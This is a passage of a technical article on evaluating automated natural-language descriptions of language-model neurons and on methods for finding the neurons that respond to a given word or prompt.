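A description may score low because it is bad, because the simulator applied it wrongly, or because the neuron has no short description. To investigate the last possibility, OpenAI searched for combinations of neurons that are easier to describe. It started from a random combination, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the combination's weights to fit the description better, and repeated the last two steps. In layer 10, the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. So GPT-4 can write high-scoring descriptions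 for some combinations, but because the procedure optimised the score itself, 0.718 may overstate how well people would understand these combinations.

Another problem is that the simulator making the predictions is itself an opaque model, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. A high score could therefore reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than a good description. OpenAI found that people also prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, which makes it less likely that the two models are using the words in a way that people wouldn't understand.

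### Why the test text matters

Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top excerpts and random ones. The top excerpts provide activations to predict, but *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that using this mixture creates another problem.

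Their example is a neuron that is active only on "2000". Suppose its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", and the scoring set has five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description is correct for them. It is wrong only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5 per cent, so the wrong description gets a perfect score 99.5 per cent of the time.

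Adding five near misses to the original ten excerpts would show that the description is too broad. These excerpts contain "2001" but don't activate the neuron. If each excerpt is counted as on or off, the description predicts activity in ten excerpts and is right about five of them. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.5.

Huang and colleagues built a test on this principle for 300 neurons, drawn from the 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the highest scores in OpenAI's collection. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote a sentence around each one. If the description is right, the neuron should be active on all of them. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fitted the description. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95 per cent were valid.

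The average precision was 0.64, so the neuron stayed off in about a third of the cases where the description predicted activity. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the activity. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The descriptions are therefore informative but not reliable. These figures come from the top 0.6 per cent of neurons, and descriptions of the rest are presumably less accurate.

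The simulation score was almost useless for telling better descriptions from worse ones, as its correlation with F1 was only 0.1. This is partly because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to compare. Even so, a description with a score of 0.95 is not much more trustworthy than one with a score of 0.85.

The description "days of the week" was among those that failed. The neuron is also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and it is inactive on days that don't, as in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". The top examples presumably contained phrases like "on Wednesday", and GPT-4 picked the more noticeable word, as a person might well have done.

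Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions and found at least 6 where the neuron was also active on an antonym, such as "above" for a neuron described as responding to "below". Antonyms therefore make good near misses. In most cases, though, the extra activity formed a coherent pattern unrelated to the description, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. Descriptions about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

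Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30 per cent of those in OpenAI's collection contain "related to", and others are worded like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", where it isn't clear whether question marks are included. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be better than English for writing descriptions.

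### Changing the neuron

OpenAI had a causal test of its own, called ablation scoring, but mostly used correlation because it is cheaper and gave similar results. Ablation scoring replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token shift. It compares this with the shift from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

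score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations ÷ shift with the average)

If the shifts are 0.002 and 0.010, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well in the model as the real ones, and a score of 0 means they work no better than a constant. The score gives more weight to activations that affect the output, but it doesn't test whether that effect has anything to do with the description. A neuron that responds to days of the week and promotes the names of sports would score 1 if the simulator predicted its activations perfectly.

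Huang and colleagues tested the stronger claim that a neuron carries the concept in its description. Their method, the interchange intervention, uses a task the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the 2023 prompt again, replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001".

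They applied this to groups of neurons with similar descriptions, which covered numbers, verbs, places, people's names, times and plurals and included about 80,000 of the descriptions. Each concept had two tasks, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer no more often than random neurons. Neurons for numbers did better than random, but neurons chosen directly by their activations, high on words for the concept and low on other words, did better still.

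Choosing neurons by their activations worked much better than choosing them by their descriptions, so the neurons with the information were there and the descriptions didn't identify them. Two other facts could help explain why the descriptions did poorly, but not why activations did better. OpenAI's method uses only the input, so its descriptions cover what activates a neuron and not the neuron's effects. Swapping a few neurons may also do nothing because others carry the same information, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer.

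### Better descriptions from Transluce

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce improved on OpenAI's method, mainly by writing more descriptions and keeping the best. For each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they generated 25 candidate descriptions of the positive activations and 25 of the negative ones. A fine-tuned simulator then scored the candidates on excerpts that had not been used to write them.

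Neuron L31/N8883 shows why it helps to try several descriptions. Its examples, which include legal text in capitals, a Russian message about data sets and an Italian one about black holes, have no obvious common subject. Two of five early candidates were "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a description about stability and reliability, which scored 0.08. The best description, which scored 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The Italian text contains "stabilito", and the Russian word for a set, "набор", begins with the same sounds as "nab".

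Choi and colleagues then trained the describing model on the best candidates. They estimate that the untrained model would need 150 attempts to match the trained one's 50. They also got better descriptions by marking only the strongly active tokens instead of printing an activation beside every token.

To compare the results with human work, an expert described 100 random neurons from the same examples. The automatic descriptions had an average score of 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The automatic ones won for 75 of the 100 neurons. The comparison has some weaknesses:

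- The expert tried about three descriptions per neuron, against 25 for the machine.
- The simulator had learned from automatic descriptions. With an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic descriptions won for 65 neurons.
- There was only one expert, one of the paper's own authors, who spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron.

On this evidence, the automatic descriptions are about as good as those of a skilled person working quickly, and they are far cheaper. The whole collection cost $21,125, or about $0.046 per neuron. Three quarters of the total went on GPT-4o mini and the rest on GPUs for scoring. A person taking 3.6 minutes per description would need about 27,500 hours to describe only one sign of every neuron.

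A correlation of 0.61 is still modest, because it means the predictions account for at most about 37 per cent of the variation in activations (0.61²). Each scoring set had 20 excerpts where the neuron is strongly active and only five random ones, so the problem with "2000" and "2001" remains. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and said that a score for precision would make the descriptions more useful.

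None of these comparisons has a known right answer. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by building artificial units that each measured how close a text was to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". Their describing method recovered the right phrase for 88 per cent of the units, and for about 67 per cent when they added a lot of noise or restricted the text available. This test can't show how well a method works on real neurons, but a method that fails it isn't worth trying on them.

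### Measures that notice a description is too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They illustrate the problem with a unit in a vision model that is active only on pets, and six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right-hand column gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

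| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires on pets, recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog". Only "pet" gets the highest IoU (intersection over union). Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any measure. They randomly removed half of the cases that fit a description, which made it too narrow, or added extra cases, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both checks. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) passed.

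Several popular measures failed, including the difference between the unit's average activation on cases that fit the description and on cases that don't. If we add 1,000 pictures without pets to the six above, the unit's average activation is 1 on dogs and about 0.001 on everything else, so "dog" scores 0.999, while "pet" scores 1. Leaving out cats barely lowers the score for "dog" on this measure, whereas its IoU is still 0.67.

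Correlation passed when the researchers calculated it over the whole dataset, but failed on the usual mixture of top and random text. So the formula for the simulation score is sound, and the problem is the choice of text. Studies with human raters often have a similar problem. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most of them test only whether a description fits the top examples, which measures only recall.

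Importance sampling can make a sample fairer without making it huge. It draws strongly active tokens more often than they occur and then gives them less weight, so a token that is 100 times as likely to be in the sample counts for a hundredth as much. The conference version of the same work, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), tests this approach with human raters on vision models. With three raters and 180 pictures per unit, the researchers expected to pay about $2.20 per description and to have an error of 20 to 25 per cent in the correlation. Careful human checking is therefore realistic for a few dozen neurons but not for a whole model.

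Many SAE features on Neuronpedia have a score that takes less compute, called fuzzing, from the research group EleutherAI. A model gets text with some tokens highlighted and predicts from the description whether the feature is active on them. The active examples come from the feature's whole range of activations, which is a clear improvement on using only the strongest ones. But the highlighted tokens in the inactive examples are random, so they seldom come close to fitting the description.

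EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Random tokens are hardly ever "stop", so the broad description would score well at fuzzing. Testing it on sentences such as "the bus will stop here" would show that it is too broad.

### Descriptions built from a neuron's effects

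All the descriptions so far are based on text that activates the neuron. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also bases descriptions on how the neuron affects the model's output. One method gives a describing model the 50 tokens that the neuron's output vector promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. Another sets the neuron to a high activation on 32 random prompts and gives the describing model the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method needs a large corpus.

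The text that activates a neuron and the words it promotes can complement each other. One example neuron is active on text about competition and business, and it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a description based on either the text or the promoted words alone would have missed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the average peak activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", with the neuron turned up to four different strengths. It then did the same with two random neurons. GPT-4o mini read all three sets of text and chose the one that fitted the description.

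They ran the input test on 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the description | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 85.6% |
| Top examples, Transluce's method | 89.8% |
| Tokens the output vector promotes and suppresses | 71.2% |
| Tokens that change when the neuron is turned up | 74% |

A worthless description passes half the time by luck, so the pass rate would be 85.6 per cent if 71 per cent of the descriptions were informative and half of the others passed by chance. The test is also lenient, since any difference between the averages counts, however small.

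On the output test, the descriptions based on effects did better than the others, including Transluce's. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from top examples passed 49.2 per cent of the time and those from promoted tokens 56.5 per cent. A description would pass 33 per cent of the time by chance, so the informative share would be only about 24 per cent for top examples and 35 per cent for promoted tokens. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests, although Transluce's descriptions remained slightly ahead on the input test for neurons.

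Some units have little direct effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) proposes a quick check for this in SAE features. The researchers run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with and without the feature strongly amplified. If amplification doesn't raise the probability of the tokens that the feature should promote, judging by its weights, those tokens are a poor basis for a description.

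A baseline in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For each sign, it combines 20 top examples with the tokens closest to the neuron's gate and input weights. The baseline's instructions forbid phrases such as "various textual patterns", which would fit any neuron.

### Before calling it "the X neuron"

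The following procedure takes an afternoon for one neuron. The sample sizes and cut-offs are judgement calls, but it's important to fix them before looking at the results.

1. **Turn the name into a rule.** "Days of the week" could become "above half of its maximum on any English day name, including abbreviations, wherever it is in the sentence". The rule should give the sign of the activation and leave no doubt about borderline cases.
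2. **Check what else activates it.** Take 50 tokens from a second corpus on which the neuron is above the cut-off, chosen at random rather than from the top. Count how many fit the rule. Then look at another 50 from the weaker ranges.
3. **Check that it responds to X.** Search the second corpus for cases that fit the rule, pick 50 at random, and count how many activate the neuron. This measures precision on ordinary text, which invented sentences can't do.
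4. **Write near misses.** Change one thing at a time. For "on Tuesday", try "Tuesday is", "on Google", "on holiday" and "in March". Include antonyms, translations and the same word in another sense.
5. **Compare it with something simpler.** OpenAI used a table of the neuron's average activation on each token. If such a table predicts the activations just as well, the neuron may respond to particular tokens rather than to an idea.
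6. **Intervene if the name implies an effect.** Ablate the neuron on text where X matters, and do the same with random neurons from the same layer that are about as active.

Even if all 50 cases fit the description, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

The name should be rejected if fewer than half of the strong activations in the second corpus fit the rule, because the neuron then mostly responds to something else. It should also be rejected if near misses activate the neuron about as strongly as real cases do. If many cases of X don't activate the neuron, a narrower name may work. The "days of the week" neuron might be renamed "what follows 'on'", but this new description should be tested on new sentences, because the old ones were used to write it.

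If a description fits a neuron's activations but ablating the neuron has no more effect than ablating random ones, the evidence supports saying that the neuron "responds to X", but not any claim about what it does. Calling it "the X neuron" also requires evidence that it does something other neurons that respond to X don't. About 13 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons concern numbers, or roughly 40,000 neurons, so responding to numbers isn't enough to make one of them "the number neuron".

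## Finding the neurons that respond to a word or a prompt

People who investigate a model usually start with a word, or a prompt that produced an odd answer, rather than a neuron. They want to know which of several hundred thousand neurons are involved.

Some neurons fire on a word itself. Others fire just before it, because the model is about to predict it, or on later tokens, because the word occurred earlier in the text. Miller and Neo entered a hackathon in 2023 with a neuron that predicts " an". Neel Nanda told them that their summary, "Encoding for an", sounded as if the neuron activates on " an", and that predicting it was much cooler. The distinction also matters for searching, because a search for neurons that fire on " an" wouldn't have found theirs.

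There are four main ways to search, and they differ in cost and in what they miss.

| Search | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron graphs, by token | Days of GPU time to build, then instant | Exact tokens from each neuron's top texts | Misses rare words and synonyms |
| Descriptions, by meaning | A few cents per neuron to build, then instant | Any wording of an idea | Inherits every fault in the descriptions |
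| Running the prompt | One pass through the model per prompt | Every neuron, on that prompt only | Returns neurons that are active for other reasons |
| Reading the weights | Minutes for a whole model, no corpus | Every neuron, but some layers much better than others | Misses neurons that depend on context |

### Searching neuron graphs for a token

DeepDecipher, the tool that republishes Neuroscope's data, also lets users search N2G's neuron graphs, which record the tokens a neuron fires on and the earlier tokens required for it to fire. Searching for a token returns the neurons whose graphs contain it. Garde and colleagues tried this on a six-layer model with 18,432 neurons, the only model for which they had graphs in 2023.

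| Word | Neurons found |
|---|---|
| love | 20 |
| happy | 9 |
| apple | 8 |
| hello | 7 |
| sad | 5 |
| hate | 3 |
| hola | 0 |
| morose | 0 |

They then read the eight graphs for "apple". Five were about the company, two were about the fruit and one was ambiguous. They took this as evidence that the model distinguishes the two meanings. It may well, but " Apple" and " apple" are different tokens in most vocabularies, so a neuron that responds only to the capitalised spelling would also look like a neuron for the company. Testing the neuron on a sentence that begins "Apple trees" would help distinguish the two explanations.

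The zeros are harder to interpret because the search matches single tokens, and this model's vocabulary probably splits a rare word like "morose" into two or more. If so, no token in any graph could match the word, even if dozens of neurons respond to it.

Short example lists are another possible cause. As Foote and colleagues describe it, N2G substitutes new words only for the tokens before the peak, so a graph built from 20 texts has at most 20 tokens on which the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on many gloomy adjectives, and "morose" accounts for one in 200 of those firings. The chance that none of the 20 texts peaks on "morose" is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent.

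Garde and colleagues attribute the zero count for "hola" to the training data being filtered for English. That may be part of the reason, but the neuron described earlier with Dutch and Swedish phrases in its graph seems to come from the same model, so the model does have neurons for other European languages. A greeting is also a poor test for Spanish, since "que" and "los" are far more common in written text. Garde and colleagues also use the counts for emotion words to judge how specific the model is about emotions, but those counts probably depend at least as much on how common each word is and whether it is a single token.

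Before concluding that no neuron responds to a word, it's worth checking how the tokenizer splits it, with and without a leading space, and then searching for common synonyms that are single tokens. If those searches also return nothing, the next step is to run a few sentences containing the word through the model.

A hit isn't conclusive either. The token is in the graph, but it may be there only as context, and N2G's graphs predict firing poorly in later layers.

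### Searching for a pattern instead of a word

Foote and colleagues' search lets the user specify whether the neuron should fire on a token or need it as context. A search for neurons that fire on " except" and need " everyone" as context should therefore find the neuron from their " except" graph. The example query in their paper swaps the two roles, although the paper's figure shows the neuron firing on " except", so the query as printed would probably not find the neuron.

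The same search would be nearly useless on the raw top texts. Twenty texts of 1,024 tokens each contain 20,480 tokens in total, so a word that occurs once in every 10,000 tokens would appear by chance in the top texts of about 87 per cent of neurons. N2G removes most of the irrelevant words, so a match in a graph is much stronger evidence that the neuron responds to the word.

Researchers can also search graphs without a particular word in mind. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token is both context and trigger, meaning that the neuron fires on a token only if the same token appeared earlier. They found many neurons that activate on repeated tokens. One responds to many unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeating sequence such as "ab…ab".

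This neuron would be hard to find any other way. Its activating tokens have nothing in common, so they would look like noise in a viewer, and no single word would be an obvious search term. Foote and colleagues say it "appears to be" a neuron for in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to predict later text. The graph supports the claim that the neuron responds to repetition. They would have had to ablate the neuron and measure the model's predictions to show that it helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

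### Searching descriptions by meaning

A search for "morose" in a set of descriptions can return a neuron described as "gloomy or sullen moods", because the search compares meanings. A separate model turns the query and each description into vectors, and the search ranks the descriptions by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the query's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a description at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Foote and colleagues list the need for this extra model and vector comparison as one disadvantage of descriptions, since searching a graph requires only exact matching.

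Neuronpedia offers this kind of search over its whole collection or within one model or release, but its coverage of neurons is limited. When it added 8.6 million neurons in November 2026, it announced 1.3 million community explanations with them, which could cover at most 15 per cent of the new neurons. Transluce's collection covers every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It describes positive and negative activations separately, so a result from it should always include the sign.

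Any fault in a neuron's description also affects the search. For example, the description on Neuronpedia's page for neuron 2771 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small doesn't mention any kind of text, so a search for what the neuron detects couldn't find it.

A correct description of a neuron can still be incomplete. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods which describe a neuron in a single pass struggle to capture all the concepts a polysemantic neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to cricket, tax law and apples, but its description mentions only cricket, a search for apples will miss it. A search can also return too many neurons. About 40,000 of the descriptions for GPT-2 XL are good matches for "numbers", and their order in the results depends mostly on how GPT-4 happened to word them.

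Description search is therefore most useful for finding candidate neurons when the exact word doesn't matter, but it can't show that no neuron responds to an idea.

### Running the prompt and ranking the neurons

The most direct method is to run the text through the model and see which neurons are active. This covers every neuron and needs no index, but a ten-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces 4.6 million activations.

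Ranking neurons by activation often puts those that are strongly active on nearly all text at the top. One way to correct for this is to compare each activation with the neuron's usual range, which the 10,000 random tokens recommended earlier are enough to estimate. Even keeping only activations in the top 0.1 per cent of a neuron's range leaves about 459 neurons on a typical token, most of them irrelevant to the question. Using several different sentences with the same word removes most of the accidental matches, because few neurons will pass the threshold every time.

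Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page has a public version of this search. Besides searching descriptions, a user can enter text under "Search via Inference", choose one layer or all of them, and get the units that match best, presumably by activation. In 2025 both releases on that page were collections of SAE features, so the search returned features rather than neurons. Another search, "TopK By Token", was announced in April 2025 and seems from its name to list the strongest units for each token separately. This would help a user distinguish neurons that respond to the first word of a prompt from those that respond to the last.

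Ranking neurons by activation shows what they are responding to. Finding which ones influenced the answer requires ranking them by attribution, which estimates each neuron's contribution to a chosen output. The two lists can be very different. In the following made-up example, the prompt ends with "picked" and the question is why the model prefers " an" to " a". The third column shows how much one unit of activation raises the score of " an" relative to " a".

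| Neuron | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| B | 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| D | −4 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Neuron A has the highest activation but contributes almost nothing. Neuron B has the second-highest activation and pushes the model towards " a". Neuron C contributes the most, followed by neuron D, which has the lowest activation. Neuron D's activation is negative, so it reverses an output vector that would otherwise favour " a".

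These contributions include only each neuron's direct effect on the final scores. An early neuron may affect the scores mainly through later neurons, and estimating that indirect effect requires gradients, as in the method Arora and colleagues use to trace circuits of neurons.

Transluce's Monitor, an interface for watching what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, offers both rankings. Choi and colleagues name it as one use of their neuron descriptions, which let a user go through the list much faster than by looking up each neuron. However, a user can easily misread or skip a neuron whose description is wrong, even if its rank is correct.

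Ranking neurons by their activation at a word suits questions about how the model interpreted that word. Attribution is better for explaining an odd answer, with the answer's first surprising token as the target. Both searches cover only the prompts the researcher chose to run.

### Reading the weights

It is also possible to search for a word without running any text. Vocabulary projection compares a neuron's weight vector w with the vector v of each token in the vocabulary:

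score = w · v

The viewers described earlier apply this projection to output vectors to list the tokens that a neuron promotes. A gated neuron has two other vectors to project, the gate and input vectors, which indicate what it responds to.

Suppose the token " dog" has the vector (2, 0, 1) and " bark" has (0, 2, −1). A neuron with the gate vector (1.5, 0, 0.5) has a dot product of 3.5 with " dog" and −0.5 with " bark". If its output vector is (0, 1, −1), the dot products are −1 with " dog" and 3 with " bark". The neuron responds to " dog" and promotes " bark", so a search for " dog" among the output vectors would miss it.

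One can search for a word by calculating its token's score for every neuron and sorting the results. Davies (2025), in *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, did this for the input vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. Mapping all of them to tokens took less than 15 minutes without parallel processing. Davies found neurons for "dog" and "California", among others, and fixing their activations at chosen values changed the probability of those words. With the "dog" neuron fixed this way, the chat version always talked about dogs when asked for its favourite animal.

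Davies also found that over 75 per cent of the input vectors have the same top token in the chat version as in the original model, so an index made for one should be a reasonable guide to the other. But every vector has a top token, even if its neuron has nothing to do with words, so this figure doesn't show how many of the top tokens are meaningful.

One complication is the choice of token vectors. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same table to look up the tokens they read and to score the tokens they might predict, while Llama 3.1 8B has a separate table for each. In early layers, the residual stream still contains much of the token the model has just read, and by the late layers it has shifted towards the next token. Davies used the output table, so a high score for " dog" suggests that the neuron responds to a stream that is already close to predicting " dog", which isn't necessarily the same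 as responding to the word in the text.

The sign of the match also complicates the search. Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron promotes "again", but its gate and input vectors both point away from that word, so it would be near the bottom of a list of neurons sorted by how well their input vectors match "again". A search should therefore cover both ends of the list.

### The "an" neuron

This can work well on the output side, as with Miller and Neo's neuron. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. They struggled to find a suitable prompt, and settled on one about picking a pear from a pear tree and then climbing an apple tree. Given this prompt, GPT-2 Large assigned " an" a probability of 64 per cent.

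They then replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model predict " a" instead. They ran the lemon prompt again several times, each time restoring one part of the model to the values it had on the apple prompt. Restoring the MLP in layer 31, which has 5,120 neurons, recovered 49 per cent of the original difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Restoring only neuron L31/N892 recovered 50 per cent, so the other neurons in the layer had almost no net effect on this choice.

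This is because the neuron's output vector has a far higher score for " an" than for ordinary tokens such as " any" and " had", and no other neuron in the model scores as high for " an". In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the neuron's activation was a good guide to when the model predicted " an" but a poor guide to where " an" occurred. The model's top prediction was " an" more often as the activation rose, and always at the highest activations. However, " an" was the top prediction only 1,500 times, although the text contained it 12,000 times.

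Miller and Neo then searched the weights for other neurons like this. They first looked for tokens with one neuron that clearly outscored the rest. For " though" this gave L28/N1921, but that neuron also promotes " however", so its activation was a much worse predictor of " though". They then added the requirement that the neuron score much higher for that token than for any other. The best match was L33/N4142 with the token "i". For all five top pairs, the neuron's activation was a good predictor of the token.

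This strict filter finds only neurons devoted to one token, but most neurons promote many. A neuron can also score high for a word but activate so rarely or weakly that it hardly affects the model's predictions of that word.

Miller and Neo also kept finding the same strange tokens near the top for many different neurons. Some tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens, are so rare in training that their vectors have odd lengths and directions. Doubling the length of a token's vector doubles every neuron's score for that token, so glitch tokens with long vectors can crowd out informative ones in a list of a neuron's top tokens. They are less of a problem when searching for neurons from a word, because every neuron is compared with the same token vector. The lengths of the neurons' own vectors can still distort that ranking, but dividing each neuron's score by the length of its vector corrects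 for this.

### Separating several meanings in one weight vector

A polysemantic neuron's projection often mixes unrelated tokens. If the gate vector combines a direction for dogs with one for law, the top tokens can include words about both subjects, and unrelated tokens that happen to match the combination can rank above them.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* presents ROTATE, a method for separating them. It is based on kurtosis, which measures whether a few values in a list are far more extreme than the rest. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In a vocabulary of 100 tokens, if one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 98. If half the tokens score 1 and half score −1, it is 1.

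The researchers expected neurons with a single meaning to have high kurtosis. They checked this on neurons that an earlier study had linked to single concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE looks for a direction that has high kurtosis and is still close to the neuron's weight vector w. It starts from w and changes the direction v step by step to reduce

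loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets how much kurtosis counts against closeness. Suppose w is an equal mixture of the directions for dogs and law, which are at right angles. Moving from w to the pure dog direction lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.71, a penalty of 0.29. If the kurtosis rises from 10 to 60, the logarithm goes up by 1.71. The move is worthwhile as long as λ is above 0.17.

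The program then masks the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis, here the words about dogs, and searches again. The next direction it finds might correspond to words about law. After 50 rounds, the directions together reproduce the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The researchers call these directions vocabulary channels.

The researchers tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, using each neuron's gate vector to represent what it reads. In the first test, a language model wrote some sentences that fitted a channel's description and some that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the sentences that fitted. In the second test, a judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose which of five descriptions explained the activation. One described the channel that best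 matched the text, and the other four came from other neurons. For comparison, the researchers also used the SAE features closest to the neuron's weights.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence test, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Sentence test, better SAE method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Sentence test, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
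| Matching test, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Matching test, better SAE method | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Matching test, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better than the SAE features in every case, but the matching scores overstate how often the judge recognised the right channel, because random guessing would be correct a fifth of the time. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the channel, it recognised the right one in only 36 to 50 per cent of cases.

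Finding the channels requires no corpus, but the model that described them saw both each channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that best matched the channel, taken from 2 million tokens of the Pile. The scores therefore don't show how well descriptions based only on the weights would do. A simpler method that repeatedly took the top tokens of the projection and masked them did no better than chance on Gemma.

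The researchers also removed one channel at a time from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on the others. This is encouraging, but it follows partly from the method, because they assigned each text to the channel it matched best, so removing that channel removes the largest match. This objection applies less to the output vectors, where removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87 to 90 per cent in text that the model generated from the vector. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised the frequency of those tokens by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with a lot of variation.

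For a word search, this suggests indexing the channels instead of the neurons. A search for either dogs or law would then find a neuron that responds to both. This indexing would work best in the middle and late layers, where ROTATE's advantage over random directions is greatest.

### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Vocabulary projection compares a neuron's weights with a token at the same position, so it can't show that a neuron fires on " the" because "favour" appeared fifty tokens earlier. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) presents a way to search for such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

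Because of attention, one generally can't calculate how much "favour" contributes to a neuron without knowing the rest of the text. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. That total depends on all the other words in the text.

Gibson noticed that six of the first layer's heads spread their attention widely and pay little regard to which words they are attending to. Their totals are similar from one text to another. He measured the totals once, on a single calibration text, and treated them as constants. Every word in the vocabulary then has a fixed contribution c to every neuron, and the effect of the surrounding text is approximately

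p₁ · c(word 1) + p₂ · c(word 2) + … 

where p is the weight for each position. As a made-up example, take ten tokens with a weight of 0.1 each. If "favour" contributes 8, "centre" 7, "program" −6 and the other tokens nothing, the total is 0.9. The British spellings outweigh the American one.

Neuron 704 does something close to this. The words that increase its activation most include "UK", "favour", "centre" and "whilst", and those that reduce it most include "favor", "color" and "gotten". The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so Gibson found it from the weights. The method found hundreds of such neurons, for subjects such as astronomy, religion, programming and elections. All the experiments together took less than ten minutes on one T4 GPU.

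On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads. This test doesn't cover the neuron's full activation, which also depends on the current token and the other six heads. The calculations also fix the current token as " the", so a neuron might respond differently on other words. The approximation was worse for unusual texts. For example, it underestimated a religion neuron's response to the Bible, which has an abnormal share of common words like "the". For programming text, Gibson suggests calibrating on a piece of code.

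The published list of neurons is probably tidier than the full set. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the neurons from their top words and was told to be strict and leave out those dominated by glitch tokens. Gibson also removed several neurons that seem to encode offensive stereotypes, which are among those an auditor would most want to find.

More importantly, the method works only in the first layer, and only for models that handle word order in certain ways. Llama and most other recent models use rotary position embeddings, which may make a head attend most to different words at different distances. Gibson looked briefly at such models and couldn't rule this out.

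### Searching for "apple" in all four ways

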